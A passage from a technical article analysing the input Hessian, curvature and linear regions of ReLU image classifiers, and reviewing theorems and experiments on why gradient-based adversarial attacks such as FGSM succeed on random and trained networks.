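$$\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}=0.197\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=0.197\begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.77&-0.59\\-0.59&0.20\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1.97, in the direction (3, −1), and 0, in the perpendicular direction (1, 3).

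The correct class $y$ does not appear in the formula because it enters the loss only through $-z_y$. This term is affine inside a region, so it affects the gradient but not the Hessian. If the second class were correct in the example, the gradient would change from (−0.81, 0.27) to (2.19, −0.73), but $H$ would be the same.

The formula also makes it possible to multiply $H$ by a vector $u$ with little computation. A Jacobian-vector product gives $w=Ju$, the rates at which the logits change along $u$. Subtracting the probability-weighted mean $\bar w$ from each rate and multiplying each difference by the corresponding probability gives a new vector. One backward pass then multiplies this vector by $J^{\top}$ to give $Hu$. For $u=(-1,1)$, the rates are (−2, 2) and their mean is −0.92, so the new vector is (−0.79, 0.79) and $Hu=(-2.36,\,0.79)$.

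### Why no eigenvalue is negative

The curvature of the loss along a direction $u$ is $u^{\top}Hu$. In terms of the logit rates $w$, the closed form becomes

$$u^{\top}Hu=\sum_ip_iw_i^2-\Big(\sum_ip_iw_i\Big)^2.$$

This is the variance of a random number $W$ that equals $w_i$ with probability $p_i$, since the first sum is the mean of $W^2$ and the second is the mean of $W$. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the middle matrix as the covariance of a categorical variable. A variance is never negative, so $H$ is positive semidefinite and the loss never curves downwards inside a region.

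Singla and colleagues prove the same result from the entries of the middle matrix. In row $i$, the diagonal entry is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the absolute values of the other entries add up to the same number. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, each eigenvalue lies no farther from some diagonal entry than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row, so no eigenvalue can be negative.

Each row of the middle matrix also sums to zero, so the matrix maps the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to zero. With $K$ classes, its rank is therefore at most $K-1$, and multiplying by the Jacobian on either side cannot raise it. Yao and colleagues give the slightly weaker bound of $K$. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (Tron, Fioresi and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound of $K-1$ for the "data information matrix", the average outer product of the gradients of the log-probabilities, which equals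 $H$ for a ReLU network. At most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues of $H$ can be nonzero for CIFAR-10, and at most 999 of 150,528 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Along the other directions, the loss stays exactly constant until a unit switches. This is because the variance of $W$ is zero only if every logit changes at the same rate, and adding the same amount to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image has at least 3,063 independent directions of this kind, and the gradient is perpendicular to all of them.

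How strongly the loss curves in the remaining directions depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, the curvature is $p_1p_2$ times the square of the margin's rate of change. The factor $p_1p_2$ is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.197 at a margin of 1, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. (At much larger margins the computed loss can underflow to zero.)

This probably explains why Yao and colleagues measured much larger derivatives of the loss on test images than on training images in 2018. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until its training loss was 0.001 or less, which requires almost complete confidence in the correct classes. With a batch size of 16, the network classified 78% of the test images correctly. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ was 2.7 on training images and 201 on test images, and the norm of the gradient was 0.05 on training images and 20.4 on test images.

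### The saddle-free theorem

Yao and colleagues describe the search for an adversarial perturbation as "saddle-free" almost everywhere. A saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the function rises in some directions and falls in others, can slow an optimiser down. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with convolutional and fully connected layers, with or without batch normalisation. The proof extends to max pooling, which some of their test networks use. They needed the result because their Newton-type attack uses the conjugate gradient method, which requires a matrix without negative eigenvalues.

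Positive curvature usually helps with minimisation, but an attacker in the fixed-budget problem maximises the loss. Inside one region the loss is a convex function of the input, so any interior point where the gradient is zero is a minimum over the region. The loss therefore has no peak in the interior unless it is constant there. The largest loss within the budget lies on the boundary of the allowed part of the region, either at a kink or at the limit of the budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this part is a polytope, so the loss reaches its maximum at a corner.

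### When the Hessian is close to rank one

With two classes, the gradient and the curvature always point in the same direction. In the example, the gradient is a multiple of (3, −1), and the Hessian is a multiple of that vector's outer product with itself. As the input moves from (1, 0.5) to the edge of the region at (0.75, 0.75), the margin falls from 1 to 0 and the gradient grows from (−0.81, 0.27) to (−1.5, 0.5). The gradient almost doubles in length without changing direction, so FGSM would take the same step from either point.

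With more classes the gradient can turn, because the probabilities of the wrong classes may change relative to one another. Splitting the variance of $W$ into a part between the correct class and the rest, and a part among the wrong classes, shows how much:

$$u^{\top}Hu=\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}\,(g^{\top}u)^2+(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{Var}(W\mid\text{wrong class}).$$

The first term comes from a rank-one matrix whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the gradient. The second is the variance of the rates at which the wrong classes' logits change, weighted by the relative probabilities of those classes. If this variance is small, the curvature mostly changes the length of the gradient.

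Singla and colleagues proved that $H$ tends to rank one and its eigenvector becomes parallel to the gradient when the network is nearly certain and the number of classes is large. In this limit,

$$H\approx\frac{gg^{\top}}{1-p_y}.$$

Their proof assumes that all wrong classes are equally likely, each with probability $\epsilon$. The middle matrix then has one eigenvalue of about $K\epsilon$, $K-2$ eigenvalues equal to $\epsilon$, and one equal to zero. They measure the combined size of the small eigenvalues by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 28% of the large eigenvalue for ten classes and 3% for 1,000. In simulations with random linear models, the error of the rank-one approximation fell quickly as they increased the number of classes or the confidence.

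Equal probabilities are unrealistic, since an image classifier that mistakes one dog breed for another does not assign the same probability to a teapot. But the approximation also works when one wrong class is much more likely than the others, because the variance among the wrong classes is then small. For example, suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1, the first class is correct, and the rows of the Jacobian are perpendicular and of equal length. The second eigenvalue is then about a quarter of the first, and the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the leading eigenvector is 0.995, even with only three classes and a confidence of only 84%.

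The approximation is worst when several wrong classes have similar probabilities and the input affects their logits differently. High confidence alone does not improve the approximation much, because both terms of the split shrink in proportion to $1-p_y$. The proof also extends the result from the middle matrix to $H$, which requires that the Jacobian not greatly amplify the directions with small eigenvalues.

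Singla and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 random ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. For each image, they computed one saliency map from the gradient alone and another from the gradient and the Hessian. The two maps were similar when the network's confidence was high and often differed when it was low. They found the same pattern in a network with sigmoid units, which the theorem does not cover.

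However, the experiment is weak evidence for the alignment. Without a penalty for using many pixels, the two maps are proportional to $g$ and $(2\lambda I-H)^{-1}g$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is 10 plus half the largest eigenvalue of $H$. If that eigenvalue is far below 20, $2\lambda I-H$ is close to a multiple of the identity, so the maps agree regardless of the curvature's direction. Since confidence makes $H$ small, the maps might agree for this reason alone.

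They also used the closed form to find all the eigenvalues of $H$ without storing the matrix. For an ImageNet image, $H$ has about 22.7 billion entries, which would take 91 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. They factor the middle matrix as $LL^{\top}$ and set $B=J^{\top}L$, so that $H=BB^{\top}$. The $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix $B^{\top}B$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and multiplying its eigenvectors by $B$ gives those of $H$. The decomposition took about 4.2 seconds per image on a graphics card from 2017. The method requires the full Jacobian, which would be a lot of extra computation for an attacker who needs only a few gradients.

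### Third and higher derivatives

As long as no unit switches, the logits at $x+tu$ are $z+tw$. Substituting them into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$L(x+tu,y)=L(x,y)-t\,w_y+\log\sum_ip_ie^{tw_i}.$$

The last term is the logarithm of the average of $e^{tW}$, which statisticians call the cumulant generating function of $W$. Its derivatives at $t=0$ are the cumulants of $W$. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, a measure of skewness. The loss therefore has the following derivatives along $u$:

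$$L'=\mathrm{E}[W]-w_y,\qquad L''=\mathrm{Var}(W),\qquad L'''=\mathrm{E}\big[(W-\mathrm{E}[W])^3\big],\qquad L^{(n)}=\kappa_n(W)\ \text{ for }n\ge2.$$

To get the full array of $n$th derivatives, take the joint cumulants of the $K$ variables that indicate which class was drawn, and apply the Jacobian to each index. For $n=2$ this is the closed form of $H$. Tron and colleagues calculate the next case by differentiating that closed form. Inside a region $J$ is constant, so only the middle matrix changes, and its entry in row $k$ and column $l$ changes by

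$$\delta_{kl}\,dp_k-p_l\,dp_k-p_k\,dp_l,$$

where $\delta_{kl}$ is 1 if $k=l$ and 0 otherwise, and $dp_k$ is the change in probability $k$.

In the example, the direction (−1, 1) from (1, 0.5) gives a slope of 1.08, a second derivative of 3.15 and a third of 5.81. The loss starts at 0.313 and reaches log 2, or 0.693, at $t=0.25$, where $h_2$ switches off. Successive Taylor approximations come closer to this value:

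| Terms in the approximation | Predicted loss at $t=0.25$ |
|---|---|
| First derivative | 0.582 |
| First and second | 0.681 |
| First, second and third | 0.696 |
| Exact formula | 0.693 |

An attacker can compute $w$ with one Jacobian-vector product and then use the exact formula to find the loss at every point on the line up to the first switch, and so does not need the series.

The curvature disappears if the attacker maximises a margin loss, $\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$, instead of cross-entropy. Inside a region, the margin loss is affine wherever the same class has the highest logit among the wrong classes, so its second and higher derivatives are zero there. It has an additional kink where the leading wrong class changes. Whether the input Hessian is zero therefore depends on the loss that the attacker chooses, even though the network's logits and predictions are the same.

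### Why the loss is not convex

A twice differentiable function is convex if its Hessian is positive semidefinite everywhere. The loss of a ReLU network meets this condition almost everywhere, but that does not guarantee convexity. Yao and colleagues warn of this with the example of a sum of two step functions, which is not convex even though its second derivative is zero except at the steps. ReLU networks are continuous, unlike step functions, but the same problem occurs with continuous functions. For example, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at $t=0$, where its slope falls from 0 to −1, so it is not convex.

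In the running example, the losses for the two possible correct classes have the same Hessian at every point off the kinks, because $H$ does not depend on the correct class, but only one of the losses is convex. The margin of the first class, $m = h_1+2h_2-0.5$, is a convex function of the input because it adds two ReLUs with positive weights. If the second class is correct, the loss is $\log(1+e^{m})$, which is convex over the whole input space because it is an increasing convex function of $m$. If the first class is correct, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. This loss is 0.313 at (1, 0.5) and 0.693 at (0.5, 1), which average 0.503, but it is 0.693 at the midpoint. A convex function's value at the midpoint cannot exceed the average of its values at the endpoints, so this loss is not convex.

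The kink between the two points causes the difference. If the first class is correct, the slope along (−1, 1) rises from 1.08 to 2 before the kink and then drops to 0, because the margin is constant on the other side. If the second class is correct, the slope rises from −2.92 to −2 and then jumps to 0. Between kinks the slope of the loss never falls, but at a kink it can jump either way.

Aziznejad, Campos and Unser (2021), in *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation*, describe this hidden curvature with a generalised Hessian. For a continuous piecewise-linear function, this Hessian is zero inside the regions and concentrated on the boundaries between them, just as the derivative of a step is concentrated at one point. It has rank one on each boundary because the two affine functions agree along the shared face, so their gradients can differ only in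 the direction perpendicular to it. In the example, the margin's gradient changes from (3, −1) to (1, 1) across the line $x_1=x_2$, and the difference, (2, −2), is perpendicular to that line.

Aziznejad and colleagues measure total curvature by multiplying the size of each gradient jump by the area of the face where it occurs, then summing the results. For the margin in the example, the faces are four half-diagonals of the unit square, and the total is 6, although the ordinary Hessian is zero inside every region. They propose this measure as an alternative to counting linear regions, because counting regions does not distinguish slight bends from sharp ones.

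A method that controls only the ordinary Hessian may therefore miss large changes in the gradient. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) added the largest eigenvalue from the closed form to the training loss so that nearby images would have similar gradients. The paper justifies this by bounding the change in the gradient by the distance between the images times the largest absolute eigenvalue, but the argument assumes a twice differentiable function. In a ReLU network, the penalty directly reduces the smooth change in the gradient inside regions, but it can affect the jumps between regions only by changing the weights.

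### Curvature measured over a distance

To include the kinks, one can compare the gradients at two points a finite distance apart. The finite-difference curvature along $u$ at scale $h$ is

$$C_h(x,u)=\frac{u^{\top}\big(g(x+hu)-g(x)\big)}{h}=\frac1h\int_0^h u^{\top}H(x+tu)\,u\;dt+\frac1h\sum_k\Delta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the jump in the slope at the $k$th kink on the line. The integral is never negative, but the jumps can have either sign. As $h$ shrinks, the segment eventually contains no kinks, and $C_h$ approaches the pointwise curvature $u^{\top}Hu$. In the example, with $x=(1,0.5)$ and $u=(-1,1)$, it depends strongly on the scale once the segment crosses the kink at 0.25:

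| Scale $h$ | $C_h$ if the first class is correct | $C_h$ if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| 0.1 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 0.2 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.3 | −3.59 | 9.75 |
| 0.5 | −2.15 | 5.85 |

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature along a vector $v$ by approximating $Hv$ with $\big(g(x+hv)-g(x)\big)/h$ for a finite $h$. They note that the Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is exactly zero, but call this "very local" and argue that adversarial examples depend on variation over a larger neighbourhood. They trained networks to keep the gradient difference small, using steps of length 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) objects that this method only penalizes differences between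 gradients. For a ReLU network that is an advantage, because a gradient difference includes the effect of the kinks, which the exact Hessian omits.

Two papers from 2018 reached different conclusions about curvature and robustness, perhaps because they measured curvature differently. Yao and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue of the pointwise Hessian and found that it did not predict robustness. On test images, this eigenvalue was 100 for their network trained with batches of 512 and 235 for the one trained with batches of 32. Yet the first network was less robust, with an accuracy of 13% under FGSM at a budget of 0.02, compared with 31% for the second. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that finite-difference curvature fell sharply when they trained a network on adversarial examples, and that training for low curvature made networks more robust. The measure may not be the only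 reason for the disagreement, because Yao and colleagues varied the batch size, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues varied the training objective.

Finite differences also show the leading direction of curvature aligning less closely with the gradient than the rank-one theorem implies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the gradient with the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using an 18-layer residual network. The average cosine between them was 0.43, or about 65 degrees. After further training on adversarial examples, it was 0.90, or about 26 degrees. Two random directions in this space would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the gradient is a useful guide to where the loss curves most. But in the network without adversarial training, most of the leading eigenvector is perpendicular to the gradient. Kinks could cause this, since each one adds curvature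 perpendicular to its own boundary, whichever way the gradient points. With ten classes, variation among the wrong classes' logits could also contribute.

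## How far the linearity extends over the distance of an attack

An attacker needs only one gradient if the network behaves like a single linear function over the whole length of the attack. It always does if the image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. It can also do so when the path between them crosses many kinks, as long as the gradient changes only slightly at each one or the changes cancel. Counting the kinks between two images shows whether they share a region, but finding out whether the first gradient is still useful at the end of the path requires comparing gradients.

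Even a large change in the gradient may not matter. Over a step $u$, a function $f$ changes by

$$f(x+u)-f(x)=\int_0^1 u^{\top}\nabla f(x+tu)\,dt,$$

so only the gradient's component along the step has any effect. In the two-input example, the margin's gradient changes from (3, −1) to (1, 1) across the line $x_1=x_2$. The difference is 89% as long as the first gradient. But the slope along the direction (1, 1) is 2 on both sides, so an attacker who crosses the kink at a very shallow angle would hardly notice it.

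### Cutting a line at every kink

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur) introduces ExactLine, which finds every kink on the line between two inputs. The algorithm cuts the line at the first layer's kinks, treats each piece as a new line for the second layer, and repeats this for each layer up to the output.

In the two-input example, the hidden units switch 56% and 71% of the way along the line from (1, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.4). A second hidden layer with one unit, whose pre-activation is the margin, adds another kink. The margin falls from 1 to −0.28 on the first piece, so the new unit switches 78% of the way along that piece. An affine function preserves proportions along a line, so this fraction also holds in the input space, which puts the kink 43% of the way along the whole line. The margin stays negative on the other two pieces, so there are four pieces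 in total. The algorithm needs only the network's values at the ends of each piece, and no gradients or matrices.

A network with $l$ ReLU layers of $n$ units each divides a line through its input space into at most on the order of $n^l$ linear pieces, and in practice far fewer. Three convolutional networks divided the lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images into averages of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces.

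The algorithm is slower on large networks with max pooling because it has to follow the line through every pooling window to find where a different entry becomes the largest. On networks built for ImageNet this took over an hour, and storing the activations for thousands of endpoints often took hundreds of gigabytes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore ran their adversarial experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

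### Regions between an image and its adversarial counterpart

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples, which they took to assume that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. They drew a line from each test image to an FGSM image that the network misclassified, counted the linear pieces along it, and divided by its length. They did the same for a random perturbation of equal size.

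For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, with a perturbation of 3%, the density was 213 linear pieces per unit of length in the FGSM direction and 129 in a random direction. If the length is Euclidean and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the FGSM line is about 1.66 long and passes through about 350 pieces. Changing every pixel value by 1/255 in the FGSM direction, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, would take the image through about 46 pieces.

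The table gives the density in the FGSM direction divided by the density in a random direction. DiffAI is a training method that uses bounds on the network's outputs over all allowed perturbations to help make robustness provable.

| Dataset | Training | Median ratio | Middle half of the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |
| MNIST | PGD | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
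| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 1.78 | 1.60 to 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 1.67 | 1.47 to 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.84 | 1.65 to 2.10 |

On CIFAR-10, the FGSM direction clearly crosses more linear regions than a random direction, however the network was trained. On MNIST the effect is weaker, and for about a quarter of the lines or more, the random direction crosses more. The FGSM direction probably tends to cross more regions because the gradient is a weighted sum of the hidden units' weight vectors. Moving along it changes many pre-activations faster than moving in a random direction does, so more of them reach zero.

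The training method also changed the density of the pieces. In the FGSM direction on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had 3.4 times as many pieces as the DiffAI network and 1.5 times as many as the PGD-trained one (both medians). On MNIST the PGD-trained network had slightly more pieces than the ordinary one, so adversarial training does not always reduce the number of pieces.

### Whether the linear explanation survives

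These counts rule out a shared region, at least for the networks and perturbations in the experiment. But Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that Goodfellow and colleagues' argument would still hold if the gradient stayed "reasonably constant" along the line. They compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in every piece, weighted each difference by the length of the piece, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the tangent plane at the image is a poor approximation to the network over this distance.

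If the 250% error is the length of the difference between the two gradients divided by the length of the first, a change of direction alone can account for at most 200%, which happens when the gradient reverses. The gradient must then also have grown, on average to at least 1.5 times its original length.

Part of that growth could come from softmax instead of kinks, since the loss gradient can grow inside a linear region without changing direction. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 3 at an image, and an attack moves the image to the decision boundary without leaving its linear region. The loss gradient differs from its starting value by 353% on average over the path, but FGSM would still take the right step. If the comparison used loss gradients, the 250% figure overstates how much the network itself departs from linearity.

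A change in the gradient's direction can be harmless too. In 3,072 dimensions, a random vector 2.5 times as long as the gradient has a component of only about 0.045 gradient lengths along any given direction. The gradient's own component along the FGSM step is about 0.8 gradient lengths, if its entries are roughly normally distributed. A random change of 250% in the gradient would therefore alter the slope along the step by only about 6%. Real changes are not entirely random, since the path crosses those kinks whose units respond to the step, but the calculation shows that the size of the error alone is a poor guide to how much the slope along the step changes. A more direct test would compare the loss at the adversarial image with the loss predicted from the first gradient.

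Sotoudeh and Thakur also calculated the average gradient along the line from a black image to a test image, a quantity researchers use to explain predictions. On the network with about 14,100 linear pieces per line, 269 evenly spaced gradients were enough to come within 5% of the exact result, or 223 with a better summation rule. An attacker who wants the average slope over a long path can therefore ignore most of the kinks. However, an average can converge even if the individual gradients vary widely, and a single gradient would not have been enough.

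### Gradient length and image size

Evidence for the linear explanation comes mostly from smaller perturbations. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using PGD training, FGSM training and gradient penalties. They attacked each network with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average length of the loss gradient predicted the share of successful attacks almost perfectly, whatever the training method. Penalising the gradient also gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on PGD attacks, although the penalty uses only the first derivative.

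They concluded that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. This conflicts with ExactLine's results less than it seems to, because their budget is only a sixth of the 3% in the bird example. Their evidence also consists of averages over whole networks. It shows that networks with long gradients are easy to attack, but a long gradient at one image could still be a poor guide to the loss some distance away.

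The same paper corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about dimension. Their formula for the effect of an attack on a linear score, $\varepsilon mn$, grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$ for a fixed average weight magnitude $m$. But designers usually choose initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to $n$, so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. The average magnitude then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and the effect of the attack grows only as $\sqrt n$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, an attacker can shift such a score by about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and 9.7 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, so does the score without an attack.

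Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that deep ReLU networks behave the same way at initialisation. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths between them that pass only through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Adding a layer multiplies the number of paths, but the standard weight variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit compensates exactly, because the 2 makes up for the half of the units that are off. The gradient's typical $\ell_2$ length therefore does not depend on depth or width, and its individual entries shrink as $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ network inputs. Its $\ell_1$ norm, which determines how much an $\ell_\infty$ attack can raise the loss to first order, grows as $\sqrt d$.

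The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual networks, and assumes that half of the units are off regardless of the weights. Since the assumptions fail after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the prediction by experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of weights on each size. The $\ell_1$ norm of the trained networks' gradients still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so vulnerability increased with image size, although clean accuracy did not change. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth until it disappeared. These tests used a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest change that an image file can store, so they do not measure how far the gradient remains accurate.

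### Why one step works on a random network

Several theorems address how far the linearity extends over the distance of an attack for networks with random weights and a single output $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class. They measure perturbations in the $\ell_2$ norm.

If $f$ is linear with a randomly oriented weight vector $w$, then $|f(x)|$ is typically about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt d$, because two random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the distance to the decision boundary is

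$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}\approx\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

This is 1.8% of the length of $x$ for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

For a nonlinear network the argument also needs the gradient to stay nearly constant over that distance. Let $r$ be the largest change in the gradient within reach of the step, as a fraction of the gradient's length at $x$. Suppose that the attacker takes a step that would change the output by $-c\,f(x)$ if the network were linear. The actual change differs from this by at most $c\,r\,|f(x)|$, so the sign is certain to flip if

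$$r<1-\frac1c.$$

If the step is twice as long as the distance to the linear boundary, then $c=2$ and the guarantee allows the gradient to change by up to 50%. The change must be less than 100% however long the step is. The average change on trained networks was over 250%, so the argument cannot explain why FGSM succeeded there. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it also counts gradient changes perpendicular to the step, which do no harm.

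*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that attacks succeed on random ReLU networks of fixed depth in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. The attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, but needs many small gradient steps. The proof shows that the gradient never becomes short near $x$, though not that it stays constant. Moving a small distance can switch off only a few of the strongly active units, and when each layer is narrow compared with its input, the remaining units still carry the signal to the output. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore keeps making progress, even if the gradient changes direction.

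One step is enough for networks with one hidden layer, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell^{\top}x),$$

where $\psi$ is the activation function, the $w_\ell$ are random vectors of length about 1, and each $a_\ell$ is +1 or −1 at random. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, both the output and the gradient's length are of order 1, so a step of order 1 can change the sign. With a smooth activation function, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is only of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore hardly changes until the step approaches $\sqrt d$, the length of the input itself.

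The Hessian of a ReLU network doesn't capture the changes in gradient at the kinks, so Bubeck and colleagues instead bound the difference between the gradients at two points. Their proof requires at least on the order of $d\log^2 d$ hidden units, but fewer than about $\exp(d^{0.24})$.

A path can cross hundreds of kinks without much effect on the gradient, as a rough calculation with this network shows. With $d=3{,}072$, an input of length 55.4 and $k=100{,}000$ ReLU units, the output and the gradient's length are both typically about 0.71, so the boundary is about 1 unit away. A step of that length in a typical direction turns the input by about 1 degree and switches 0.57% of the units, or 574. Each switch changes the gradient by a vector of length $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.0032. Because these vectors have random signs and almost perpendicular directions, their sum has a length of only about $0.0032\times\sqrt{574}$,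 or 0.076, which is 11% of the gradient's length.

Making the network wider increases the number of kinks in proportion to $k$ but leaves the 11% unchanged, because each kink becomes weaker. Region counts are therefore a poor way to compare the nonlinearity of networks of different widths. Sotoudeh and Thakur declared the basic assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis false. The weakening of the kinks helps explain how Bubeck and colleagues could still describe their theorems as confirming that hypothesis two years later. The theorems concern the gradient's stability in random networks, and their ReLU case allows for any number of kinks.

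Bubeck and colleagues note that for ReLU networks the attacker does not need to compute the gradient at $x$, because a step along the sum of all the vectors $a_\ell w_\ell$ also works, whatever the input. About half of the units are on at any input, so this fixed direction makes an angle of about 45 degrees with every input's gradient. This is one possible explanation for "universal" perturbations, which fool image classifiers on many different images.

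### More layers and any width

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, for example when each layer's width is at most a fixed power of any other's. The change in the gradient between two inputs is a sum with one term for each layer. Each term is the product of the layers before that layer, the change in its mask of on and off units, and the layers after it. The proof has to show that every term is small for all inputs in a ball around $x$. This is easier after a narrow layer, because the ball's image there has few dimensions, so the proof treats the stretches between the narrowest layers separately.

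Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limits on width. They found those limits puzzling because they might suggest that extremely wide networks are more robust. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around $x$. This is hard to prove directly because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. But in a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the first layer's activation pattern only through the pre-activations at $x$. With these fixed, the part of the weight matrix that acts on directions perpendicular to $x$ is still random, which lets Montanari and Wu calculate how the output changes over the step. For deeper networks, they repeat the argument layer by layer.

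| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width | Attack | Perturbation relative to the length of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small steps | About $1/\sqrt d$, times logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU | One | Above about $d\log^2d$, below about $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | One step | Of order $1/\sqrt d$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number | Less than exponential in the narrowest width | One step | Of order $1/\sqrt d$, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth |
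| Montanari and Wu | Fixed number | Any width that grows with $d$ | One step | $1/\sqrt d$ times a factor that may grow as slowly as one likes |

These theorems concern the limit of very large networks. If the unspecified constants in Bubeck and colleagues' ReLU theorem were all 1, no width would satisfy its conditions for inputs of fewer than about 2.4 million numbers. Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers and $d_{\max}$ the largest width. Even with $C=1$ and one hidden layer as wide as the input, that width would be a number with about 780 digits. The proofs probably require far larger networks than necessary. Random networks of ordinary size may well be nearly linear over the distance of an attack, as the calculation with 100,000 units suggests, but the theorems do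 not guarantee it.

Random ReLU networks can be too deep to have adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random ReLU network with at least $d^3$ layers, where $d$ is the input dimension, and a suitable width is so close to constant that its output very probably has the same sign for every input of a given length. It then has no adversarial examples of that length. This happens because each random layer brings different inputs closer together in direction. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0 before the first layer, about 0.32 after it and 0.49 after the second, and the cosine continues towards 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d^3$ is about 29 billion layers, so this does not protect any real classifier.

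At more realistic depths, the one-step attack might fail even where adversarial examples still exist. If a network assigns a substantial share of a high-dimensional sphere to each class, geometry alone guarantees that most points lie close to the boundary, but it does not give a way to find the nearest point on the other side. Montanari and Wu note that random networks become rougher functions as they get deeper, and expect this to make a single gradient step less likely to succeed.

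### From random to trained weights

Training could undermine this theory in two ways. It increases the margin on the training images, so the distance to the boundary may be much larger than $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. It also makes the weights depend on one another, so the gradient's jumps at the kinks may no longer cancel. In the calculation above, 574 jumps with random signs added up to 11% of the gradient's length. In the extreme case where they all pointed in the same direction, they would add up to more than twice its length.

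ExactLine's measurements suggest that trained networks are less linear than random ones. Over an FGSM step of 3%, the gradient of a random network with one hidden layer should change by about 20%, if the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured an average change of more than 250% in trained networks. Training, greater depth and the growth of the loss gradient through softmax could all contribute to the difference, and their experiment does not separate them.

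However, networks may behave more as they did at random initialisation on new images than on training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, gradients became shorter on training images but longer on test images. The gap grew with image size, in proportion to $\sqrt d$. They suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training data. The much larger derivatives that Yao and colleagues found on test images are consistent with this. Since attackers usually start from images outside the training set, the random-network theorems may be more relevant than their assumptions imply.

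*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* proves that a single gradient step also finds adversarial examples for trained networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weights stay close to their initial values throughout training. Such networks can still generalise well. The result does not cover networks whose weights move far during training.

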